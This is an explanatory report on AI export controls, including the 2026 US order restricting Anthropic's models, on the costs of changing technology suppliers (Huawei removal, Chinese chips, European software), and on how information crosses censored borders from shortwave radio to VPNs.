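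Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The department had never used it, according to an expert quoted by Reuters in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other power concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it a strange basis for a rule that also covered Canadians.

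The deemed export rule, which can stop a Chinese engineer in California from working on controlled technology, applies when a company releases the technology to a foreigner. The government could argue that giving a foreigner access to a model counts as release because the model could be distilled, meaning that someone could train a new model on its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the same regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Harvard Law Review concludes that the possibility of distillation shouldn't turn access into release either.

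Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a particular answer could count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyber weapon. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking every foreigner from every answer, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access. The bill was still pending at the end of June, but the House vote suggests that many lawmakers thought the Commerce Department lacked this power. An American company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Anthropic had complied within hours, under threat of criminal penalties, so the government got its way before any court had tested its claim,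 as it had with Manus.

### What a departing company would need

Suppose two AI developers move their headquarters to Singapore, one from California and one from Shanghai. Each needs chips, data centres, cloud contracts, models and staff. The table lists the main controls that could still apply to them after the move.

| | From California | From Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Seller needs an American licence once the parent company is no longer American | Seller needs an American licence |
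| Data centres and cloud contracts | No special limit on renting | Licence rules for large amounts of computing power if the parent is still Chinese |
| American models | Available unless Commerce intervenes | Suppliers may refuse a company with Chinese owners |
| Its own models | Commerce could require a licence by letter | China may require an export licence |
| Staff | Americans can leave, but still can't support advanced chipmaking in China without a licence | China may stop some people from leaving |

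Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. The Californian company would lose that exemption by moving. It would do better to choose Germany or Japan, which are not on the list.

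The company from Shanghai faces an additional rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sellers need a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. When Manus moved to Singapore in 2025, cutting its ties to China could have made Nvidia chips easier to get. Sellers would still need a licence to supply a company that made the same move now, because it would be in Singapore.

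Chinese companies also used to be able to rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Under the November rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to run a product but far too few to train a frontier model. The rule counts linked data centres together, and those already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

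The rule narrows the government's old position on remote access but doesn't abandon it, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also removes a January 2025 control that the Trump administration had never enforced, on the weights of some advanced models. But Commerce can still try to control a particular model by letter, as it did in June.

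Congress may go further. The Chip Security Act would require some way to check whether exported chips have been diverted, such as inspections or a signal that reveals their location. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner with enough warning could hide the evidence. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking potentially infeasible, but a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could be done (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

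On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The Chip Security Act would make it harder for a company to hide that it had moved its chips to another country without permission. A separate Cloud Security Act, introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse (IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

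Private suppliers also restrict who can use their models. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half Chinese-owned, wherever they operate. A founder leaving China may therefore have to replace investors as well as move the office.

### Whether AI frees companies from location

Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* argues that AI will make it easier for companies to choose where they operate. Tesla and SpaceX have already moved their legal home from Delaware to Texas, but companies still need managers and workers, who may not want to move. The essay argues that AI agents, which have no families and need no visas, will let companies move more of their labour between data centres as agents do more of the work, and that countries will have to compete harder for companies' business.

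This is partly right. Manus had to move about 40 people to Singapore, while a company made up mostly of AI agents could transfer its work to another data centre in hours. But that company would need a data centre with spare capacity and permission to run the model there, whereas a human programmer with a laptop can work from almost any country.

Few countries have much computing power for AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that about 75 percent of the computing power in their dataset was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in the dataset. These shares are approximate because the dataset covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and they may have changed because companies have built many data centres since.

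The New York Times reported in 2025 that Oxford University researchers had counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of those that other organisations could use. A company that moves its AI agents from Virginia to an Amazon data centre in Frankfurt still depends on an American supplier. During the June order, customers couldn't get Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft either.

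Inference Magazine expects companies to choose countries with plenty of computing power, cheap electricity and favourable rules. If that is right, countries with little computing power will struggle to attract them, however good their laws are.

Open-weight models avoid part of this problem. Their developers publish the weights, so a company can download a model and run it on its own computers, where nobody can switch it off remotely. American export rules also exempt software already widely available, and the abandoned January 2025 control covered only closed models.

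Anthropic's tests give some idea of how good this fallback is. Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's report said Fable had found, and could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one. It comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of its Kimi K2 models. The report concerned fairly simple flaws, so the result doesn't make Kimi K2.7 Fable's equal in general, but a company cut off in June would not have lost all of its AI capability.

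Falling costs help too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company with only a tenth of the budget needed for some level of performance today could afford it in about 11 months. The cost of scoring 75 percent on one test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

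For a company that uses AI to translate documents or answer customers, last year's performance at a tiny fraction of the price may be good enough. It is much less useful to a bank defending itself against attackers who have this year's models. The fallback also needs chips to run on. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a company could keep any copy it already has but would depend on Chinese developers to keep publishing new ones. Attackers can also download the same models, and no supplier can cut them off.

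### A kill switch against allies?

Many European politicians called the June order a kill switch, meaning Washington could turn off their countries' technology at will. The French member of parliament Philippe Latombe said it disproved claims that the United States would never do this to Europe. Bruno Retailleau, a likely presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on foreign technology could be unplugged overnight.

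The French law professor Théodore Christakis thinks they misread it. In *The Anthropic episode* (2026), he argues that the government wanted the models withdrawn for everyone, and reportedly began by asking Anthropic to withdraw them voluntarily. It had no obvious power to stop Americans from using an American product at home, so it used export control, the strongest tool available at short notice, which works by distinguishing foreigners from Americans. Christakis still thinks nationality is a poor test of danger, because the order restricted French defenders of hospitals but not American criminals.

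This account is convincing for the first two weeks, when Americans lost the models too, but it fits the period after 26 June less well. The government then let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for foreign partners. Washington may not have meant to disadvantage its allies, but once it could choose who got access, it put American organisations first.

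Rozenshtein also uses the phrase "kill switch", but to describe the order's global effect, not to claim that Europe was the target. A foreign company that depends on an American model has to plan for that effect whatever the motive. The motive matters more for guessing when another shutdown might happen. Better testing before release should make one less likely if the aim was to fix a security flaw, but it would help much less if the government was partly punishing Anthropic, which it had been fighting over military use of the company's models.

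The possibility that customers would leave may have helped end the order. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that the government wanted to settle quickly because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could help Chinese companies win foreign sales. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic had changed its safeguards, so it is hard to say how much the threat of exit contributed.

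The government still sought more control over new models. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted organisations. In August the administration completed an unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes as licensing in all but name.

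## What it costs a country to change its technology suppliers

When Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June 2026, most customers could move to another model the same day. A country that wants to stop depending on American or Chinese technology has much more to replace. Economists call the expense of changing supplier a switching cost, and the customer pays it even if the new product is just as good and just as cheap.

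A high switching cost also lets the current supplier charge more. If leaving would cost a government €5 billion and the next contract runs for five years, the supplier can charge almost €1 billion a year more than a rival, ignoring interest, and still keep the customer.

### The costs in an AI stack

An AI stack is the set of layers an AI service depends on: chips, cloud, models and the software built on them. Replacing a stack involves several kinds of costs.

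| Cost | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Buying new chips and servers before the old ones wear out |
| Software | Rewriting programs made for one family of chips, usually Nvidia's |
| Data | Copying files out of one cloud and converting them for another |
| Staff | Training people, who work more slowly while they learn |
| Overlap | Running both systems until the new one is reliable |
| Retaliation | Tariffs, sanctions or lost sales imposed by the old supplier's government |

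Retaliation often hits someone other than the customer who switched. Sweden barred Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment, from its 5G networks in 2020. Huawei's Swedish rival Ericsson had argued against the ban, but in 2021 China Mobile cut Ericsson's share of a large 5G order from about 11 percent to 2 percent. The United States made a similar threat in December 2025, when its trade representative named SAP, Mistral and other European companies that could face restrictions if the EU kept enforcing its technology rules against American companies.

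### Removing Huawei from mobile networks

The removal of Huawei equipment is the best-measured case of countries changing a technology supplier. Governments feared that China could use the equipment to spy on or disrupt their networks, which Huawei denies. The change was a fairly easy case, because Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung sell equipment that does the same job.

| | United States | Britain | Germany |
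|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | May 2026 for most operators, with extensions | End of 2027 for all 5G equipment | End of 2026 for the core, end of 2029 for management systems |
| Who pays | Federal government | Operators | Operators |
| Expected cost | $4.98 billion | Up to £2 billion | No official figure |
| Progress | 53 of 126 projects complete in June 2026 | Core traffic moved; no public record of full compliance | Antennas largely exempt so far |

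In the United States, most buyers of Huawei equipment were small operators, many of them rural. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) estimated in 2020 that replacing the equipment would cost about $1.8 billion. The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) puts the approved estimates at $4.98 billion. Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, and the FCC could not borrow the remaining $3.08 billion until 2025. Progress then sped up, from 13 finished projects in December 2025 to 53 six months later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). But about 35 percent of the operators still filing progress reports had trouble getting new equipment, twice the share six months earlier.

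Britain banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and gave operators until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had. Technology Decisions' *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G* quotes the minister's estimate that earlier limits would delay 5G by a year and cost up to £1 billion, and that the purchase ban alone would add another year and up to £500 million.

The telephone company BT had said that the earlier limits on Huawei equipment would cost it £500 million, and it feared that a full ban would cost much more. The ban did not raise the cost, because BT had until 2027 to remove the equipment (Total Telecom, *BT 2027 deadline for Huawei removal wont increase costs as feared*). A BT executive later gave the same figure of £500 million (City AM, *BT boss says Huawei ban cost firm £500m*).

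Removing Huawei equipment has taken British operators longer than planned. The government relaxed two interim deadlines that could have caused network outages (*Huawei legal notices issued*). BT then missed the later deadline for its core, the central part of the network that routes calls and data, although over 99 percent of core traffic had moved (ISPreview's *BT miss deadline to remove all Huawei kit from UK core network* (2024)). It is hard to tell whether operators will meet the 2027 deadline. Even Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, holds no list of breaches and refers questions to a government department (*Freedom of Information request* (2026)).

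Germany chose to remove less. Its interior ministry's contracts with the three main operators cover the core and the critical functions of the software that manages the rest of the network (BMI, 2024). The government told parliament it has no information on the cost to operators, according to heise's *5G Security Network*. In November 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the regulator planned to classify every function of a 5G base station as critical. That could force Huawei out of the antenna sites too, though dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026) notes that the plan was not final and all network operators opposed it.

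### Why the estimates differ

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would make operators throughout the EU remove equipment from high-risk suppliers within three years of the law taking effect. Estimates of the cost range from about €10 billion to €57 billion.

GSMA Intelligence's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* (2026) estimates the cost of removal at €30–40 billion. Seven operator groups paid for the study and supplied its data, and most of them would have to pay for the removal. An editor at the trade publication Light Reading says that Huawei provides much of the funding of GSMA, the industry body to which GSMA Intelligence belongs. Huawei denies any role in the study (Digi.no's *Huawei for dyrt å erstatte i Europa*). The study is criticized in *Fact-Check* by Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy that has argued for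 years for removing Chinese equipment.

| Author | Interest | What the estimate covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Proposed the law | EU mobile networks | €10–13 billion |
| GSMA Intelligence | Paid by operators | EU mobile, fixed and transport networks | €30–40 billion |
| China Chamber of Commerce to the EU, with KPMG | Represents Chinese companies | Losses to EU telecoms over five years | €57 billion |
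| Strand Consult | Campaigns for removal | Huawei 5G radio equipment in Germany | €2.5 billion |

Huang (2026) points out in *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear* that much of the gap comes from what each estimate includes. For mobile networks alone, GSMA Intelligence estimates €16–22 billion, about 1.6 times the Commission's figure. Strand Consult's German estimate is slightly inconsistent, since 46,000 sites at €50,000 each come to €2.3 billion. Even so, its €1.1 billion figure for Deutsche Telekom is nearly four times its estimate of the company's annual spending on radio equipment in Germany.

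The deadline matters as much as the price, because operators replace old equipment anyway. Suppose equipment lasts L years, its ages are evenly spread, and operators stop buying it when the government announces a ban with a deadline D years away. An item with r years of life left loses r − D years if r is greater than D, and otherwise loses nothing. Averaged over all the equipment, the share of its original cost that goes to waste is

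(L − D)² / (2L²).

If equipment lasts ten years, an immediate ban wastes 50 percent of its cost, a three-year deadline wastes 24.5 percent and a seven-year deadline, like Britain's, wastes 4.5 percent. These figures support Strand Consult's complaint that GSMA Intelligence's study treats a gradual upgrade as a sudden one. The study counts the full price of new equipment, although operators would have bought some of it later anyway. But a longer deadline saves this much only if operators stopped buying Huawei equipment early, and many did not.

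GSMA Intelligence also expects the price of mobile equipment to rise by 24 percent once there are fewer suppliers. Strand Consult replies that prices fell while the number of major suppliers shrank from more than twenty to a handful. But technical progress could have lowered prices despite weaker competition.

Operators who delayed may now get more time. In September, EU governments proposed a more flexible deadline for removing risky suppliers, which would depend on the risk and the alternatives available (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*). Deutsche Telekom has urged the German government to resist the Cyber Security Act (Seyfferth, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*, 2026). The Austrian operator Drei told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that replacing equipment at several thousand sites would cost it several hundred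 million euros (*Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines*, 2026).

### China's move away from American chips

China faces a harder task in trying to replace the Nvidia chips on which most of its AI companies built their software. Programs written with Nvidia's CUDA tools have to be changed to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Common programming frameworks handle some of these changes, but engineers still have to rewrite the parts they had tuned for speed.

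DeepSeek's experience shows that training an AI model is harder to move to a new supplier's chips than inference, which means running a finished model. After its R1 model became famous in early 2025, Chinese officials encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei chips. In August, the Financial Times reported that training had failed repeatedly, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The problems delayed the new model by months. Training is harder to move because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and one fault can stop them all.

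Others have since trained models on Huawei chips. Huawei trained its own large language model on about 6,000 of them in 2025, and in January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026 with support for both Huawei and Nvidia chips, but said a shortage of computing power limited how many customers the larger model could serve.

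Much of the lost performance can be recovered with work. The founder of iFlytek, a Chinese speech and AI company, said in 2025 that Huawei's chips were at first 20 percent as efficient as Nvidia's at training the company's reasoning model, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80 percent. iFlytek is under American sanctions and advertises its use of Chinese hardware, so he had reason to stress the improvement.

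Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei's 384-chip system offered about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system in 2025 but used nearly four times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for the same amount of computing.

The state covers part of these costs. In 2024 China set up a chip investment fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), although the money is for the whole chip industry. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Reuters reported that the government had also told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, which gives Huawei guaranteed customers. Nobody has published the total cost of the change.

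China had less to lose by switching than most countries would, because American export controls had already cut it off from Nvidia's best chips. It also has a huge home market and thousands of chip engineers. Even so, when the research firm TechInsights took apart some of Huawei's AI chips in 2025, it found parts from Taiwan and South Korea.

### Europe's move away from American software

The International Criminal Court began to change its software after the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 over the court's investigation of Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court, but did not deny that Khan's account was disconnected. That October the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package managed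 by a company owned by the German government.

The International Criminal Court is a small customer, with about 1,800 workstations. It can replace its own office software, but it can't replace the payment services its judges lose under US sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge whom the United States sanctioned, has described losing accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal and the use of most bank cards.

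The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has gone further than most in replacing Microsoft software. In 2025 it moved more than 40,000 mailboxes to open-source software, and it has replaced Microsoft Office on nearly 80 percent of its computers outside the tax administration. The rest depend on specialist programs that need Word or Excel. The state expected to save €15 million a year in licence fees for a one-off cost of €9 million in 2026. Those figures, from the minister responsible for the policy, leave out the time staff lost when email failed or arrived late. Judges and police officers complained about these email problems.

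Governments can also reverse a switch. Munich had moved about 15,000 computers to the Linux operating system by 2013, but its council voted in 2017 to return to Windows.

European leaders want to change suppliers for more than office software. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, the European Commission proposed laws on chips, cloud and AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the package aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. The order brought more calls for independence, but governments were still divided over how much to spend, according to Bertuzzi in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. The EU had already scaled down its plans for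 AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models (Shamir, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*).

### Easy and hard layers

| Layer | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Usually low | Many suppliers accept requests in the same format |
| Office software | Moderate | Old documents and specialist programs |
| Identity systems | High | Other programs rely on them to check who is logging in |
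| Cloud | High | Programs use one supplier's own databases and tools |
| Chips | Very high | Few makers, and software tuned to their products |

If a ministry's programs send requests to models through a common interface, changing the model may need only a new address, password and model name, though someone still has to test whether the new model does the work as well. Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, argues that European public bodies have not yet built American models deeply into their work. That advantage may not last, because a public body that builds hundreds of AI agents with one company's tools will find it much harder to switch suppliers.

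Law can lower some of these costs. From January 2027 the EU's Data Act will bar cloud companies from charging customers to move their data to a competitor. Customers will still have to pay to rewrite any programs that depend on the old provider's database.

Changing AI chip suppliers is difficult because other sellers are hard to find, even though the chips don't last long. If an AI chip has a useful life of five years, a three-year deadline wastes only 8 percent of its cost by the formula above, much less than for ten-year telecoms equipment. But while a telecoms operator that gives up Huawei can buy from Ericsson, a European cloud company that gives up Nvidia will mostly find other American designs or Huawei's chips.

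### Independence or a new dependence

European countries could remove Huawei without becoming dependent on the United States because two of the main alternatives, Ericsson and Nokia, are European. They have no similar option for AI computing power, most of which the United States and China control. G42 in the Emirates gave up Chinese hardware and came to depend on American approval for its chips. Bertuzzi reports that just before the June order, the EU was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply.

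Taking some layers of technology from each power can make a country more vulnerable than relying on one. Suppose each power has a 10 percent chance of cutting off a customer in a given year, and the two decide independently. A service that needs chips from one power and a cloud from the other stops if either acts, a risk of 19 percent. If the service can run entirely on either power's technology, it stops only if both act, a risk of 1 percent. But the country must then keep two systems working every year, so the overlap cost becomes permanent.

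Countries can also try to deter others from cutting them off by making a cutoff harmful to the country that imposes it. Shamir suggests that Europe host data centres that American AI companies need, and work with Japan, South Korea and other countries in the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. But hosting data centres gives limited leverage, since American companies must obey the US government wherever their servers are.

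The threat of losing customers has already changed how suppliers behave. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. But two months later the legal director of Microsoft France told a French senator under oath that he could not guarantee the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent.

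## Ideas across closed borders: from shortwave radio to VPNs

People who can't leave a country may still be able to hear what others say outside it. Preserving an idea abroad does little for people at home unless it can reach them. Radio Liberty, an American-funded station in Munich, broadcast readings of banned Russian writers such as Boris Pasternak to Soviet listeners, along with texts that dissidents had circulated privately.

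### Shortwave radio and the Soviet Union

Western stations could not run ordinary surveys in the Soviet Union, so researchers for Radio Liberty interviewed more than 50,000 Soviet citizens who travelled abroad between 1972 and 1990, according to a summary from the Hoover Institution. Because travellers were not typical citizens, a computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided the population into 240 groups by age, sex, education, region and whether people lived in a town, so that groups who rarely travelled still counted in proportion to their size (Hoover Institution). The model could not correct for the possibility that people whom the state trusted to travel listened less than others in their group, or were less willing to admit listening.

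The researchers estimated that Western radio reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in an average week, and more than 50 million people a week in 1989. Surveys inside Russia in the early 1990s broadly agreed, suggesting that 30 to 40 percent of adults had listened at some time during the Cold War. (Official figures could be worse than the travellers' answers. Poland's state pollsters deliberately lowered their estimates of the audience under martial law to please the party leadership.)

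The Soviet Union jammed Western stations, transmitting noise on their frequencies to drown them out. It eventually built about 3,000 jamming transmitters against about 150 Western broadcast transmitters, according to the Hoover Institution's *Cold War Broadcasting Impact*. Eugene Parta, who directed the audience research, writes in the Hoover Institution's *Trends in Listening to Western Broadcasters in the USSR* that jamming cost considerably more than broadcasting. The broadcasters' association AIB (2020) calls this a theory.

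Jamming reduced listening. About half of the listeners in one study tuned in less often after the Soviet Union began jamming most of the main stations again in August 1980. After it stopped jamming Radio Liberty in November 1988, the station's weekly audience rose from 10 percent of adults to almost 17 percent by late 1989. But the total audience for Western radio grew only slightly, since most of the new listeners had switched from other Western stations. The total had changed more in 1986, when it fell from 25.6 to 18.9 percent while the jamming continued. Soviet newspapers and television were becoming livelier at the time, so people probably had less reason to struggle with a foreign signal.

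Most travellers said they listened for news, but Soviet sociologists found that 69 percent of listeners tuned in for music, 45 percent for international news and 38 percent for news about their own country. Both results may be right, because young people liked the music but rarely travelled abroad. People with liberal views listened most, while Communist Party members listened about as much as everyone else.

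The effect of Western radio varied. During the Polish crisis of 1980–81, Soviet media persuaded many people that the independent trade union Solidarity threatened them, and Western radio struggled to change their minds. In June 1953, by contrast, RIAS, the American station in Berlin, told East Germans about the strikes and helped the protests spread across the country.

### West German television and contented viewers

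By the 1980s, 85 to 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television. Scholars widely believed that the broadcasts had weakened the government by showing people a richer and freer country. In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this belief using the fact that hills and distance kept the signal out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east.

They used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from eight districts. An East German research institute had carried it out between November 1988 and February 1989. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would have been misleading, because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared Dresden with the seven other districts. In its simplest form, their estimate is

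effect of watching = (S₁ − S₀) / (V₁ − V₀).

Here S is average support for the government and V is the share of people who watched. The subscript 1 stands for the districts with reception and 0 for Dresden. About 98 percent of respondents watched in the districts with reception and 32 percent in Dresden, a difference of 0.66. If support was 0.14 points higher in the districts with reception, the estimated effect of watching would be 0.14/0.66, or about 0.21 points.

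After adjusting for differences such as age and parents' occupations, Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television raised support for the East German regime by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale, which they describe as an increase of 11 to 15 percent. Viewers felt closer to East Germany, believed more in Marxism-Leninism and agreed more with how the government used its power.

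The comparison works only if Dresden was otherwise similar to the other districts. Its housing, health care and results in the fairly free elections of 1946 were not unusual. East Germans moved between counties only about once in a lifetime, so few could have left Dresden for better television. A smaller sample from Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception, gave a similar result.

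Entertainment seems to explain most of the effect. Watching made people about 0.4 points more satisfied with their leisure on a five-point scale. In the Dresden district, counties without reception had about 6 exit-visa applications per 1,000 residents a year, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least partial reception. When residents of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials asked the government to let it stay, reporting that people had become more content and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. In August 1988 the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

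However, people in Dresden knew that most of the country could watch programmes they couldn't, so part of the difference may reflect resentment at missing out. The effect might not be the same in a country where nobody had foreign television. The survey ended before West German television showed the exodus of 1989. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern later found no evidence that people in places with reception protested more that autumn, though news of the exodus also spread by word of mouth.

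Foreign news can also reassure people about their own country. *Information from Abroad* describes an experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, in which those who chose to read fairly positive foreign reports about other countries could end up thinking better of China, possibly because even favourable reports were more realistic than the rosy stories about life abroad that circulated in China.

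### Free internet access for students in Beijing

The Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites in China. A VPN can get past it by sending encrypted traffic through a server outside China. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what students would do with free access to the uncensored internet.

In November 2015, researchers recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, one of them among the country's best. They set aside 331 who already used tools to bypass censorship and randomly gave about two-thirds of the rest a fast, reliable tool for 18 months. Only 53 percent activated it after six rounds of reminders. When the researchers gave other students a free account with a Chinese video service, 86 percent activated it within a week.

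About 14 percent of the students who activated the tool soon stopped using it regularly. Fewer than 5 percent of the remaining active users regularly read foreign news. So out of every 1,000 students with free access, about 530 activated the tool, 456 kept using it and fewer than 23 regularly read foreign news.

Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked websites, which had little effect on reading. For the next two months they paid students $2.50 for each correct answer to quizzes based on the Chinese edition of The New York Times. Students with both the tool and the encouragement then spent about 5.6 minutes a week on the site. They kept reading it for the remaining 14 months, after the payments had stopped. About 23 percent of the newly exposed students later paid to keep their access.

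The students also knew more about censored events and expected slower economic growth. According to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, exposed students trusted the government 21 percent less and were 64 percent more likely to plan graduate study abroad. Foreign news made these students more interested in leaving China, whereas West German entertainment had reduced applications to leave East Germany.

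Fear of the authorities probably doesn't explain why so few students read foreign news at first. Most of them used the tool to visit pornographic sites at least once, even though they knew it logged their activity. Chen and Yang think the students underestimated the value of news they had never seen. Yang, who grew up in China, said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that people who have always had a filtered internet may not miss what it leaves out.

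Low demand can therefore limit the flow of information as much as blocking does. Students whose roommate read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event were 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In Chen and Yang's simulation, this spread between roommates was too weak to inform most students, even if many more received free access. If every student had also been encouraged to read foreign news, enough would have done so for the news to reach almost everyone. The students were not typical of China's population, and the tool was better than most people could afford, so ordinary users might read even less foreign news.

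### Filters, shutdowns and satellites

China's firewall can work despite its gaps if few people look for a way through it. Chen and Yang cite an estimate that 1 to 8 percent of Chinese internet users regularly paid for tools to bypass it. The government could block those tools more thoroughly, as it does around important political meetings, but many businesses need them.

Chinese companies now sell filtering systems to other governments. In September 2025 researchers and journalists published findings from more than 100,000 documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a company linked to Fang Binxing, who helped design the Great Firewall. Geedge had supplied Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. In Myanmar its system could monitor 81 million connections at once. In Pakistan it reused equipment from the Canadian company Sandvine.

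Some governments go further and cut the connection. Iran imposed a near-total shutdown for 20 days during protests in January 2026, then a nationwide blackout of about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked in late February. The blackout was the longest that Freedom House's annual survey has recorded, according to *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026), a summary on a VPN review site. Traffic stayed below 1 percent of its earlier level for much of that time and recovered to 40 percent of its 2026 peak on 26 May (EconoTimes, *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown*, 2026). A month later, Instagram and TikTok were still hard to reach even with a VPN (Habibinia, *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks*, 2026).

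A VPN doesn't work during an internet blackout. But a blackout also stops businesses from working, so a government has reason to let some of them back online. By May, Iranian providers were selling packages called "Internet Pro". Paid or licensed access resembles East Germany's exit visas, because the state can choose who gets through without opening the border to everyone.

Russia has tightened its controls more gradually. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026) report in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* that its government has gained more power over internet providers. Since September 2025, Russians can be fined for deliberately searching for material the state calls extremist, including through a VPN. The authorities blocked WhatsApp in February 2026 and promoted Max, a state-backed messaging app. They also repeatedly cut mobile internet, usually citing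 Ukrainian drones. The VPN review company Top10VPN estimated that Russian shutdowns cost the economy $11.9 billion in 2025, well over half of its estimate for shutdowns worldwide.

Satellite internet can work when a government has shut down the networks on the ground. Iranians have smuggled in tens of thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service. But the government has made using them a crime, and they are harder to hide than shortwave radios. During the January shutdown, the government also jammed their signals, much as the Soviet Union had jammed shortwave broadcasts.

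Starlink users also depend on a single company. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) warns that governments can press satellite providers to censor or monitor users. Elon Musk, who runs Starlink's owner, SpaceX, said in 2022 that Chinese officials had asked him not to sell the service in China. His car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai, which gives those officials some leverage over him.

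These restrictions are part of a longer trend. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, reports that internet freedom has declined worldwide for 16 years in a row. Hendrix and Jahangir add that only 9.1 percent of internet users live in countries that Freedom House rates as free.

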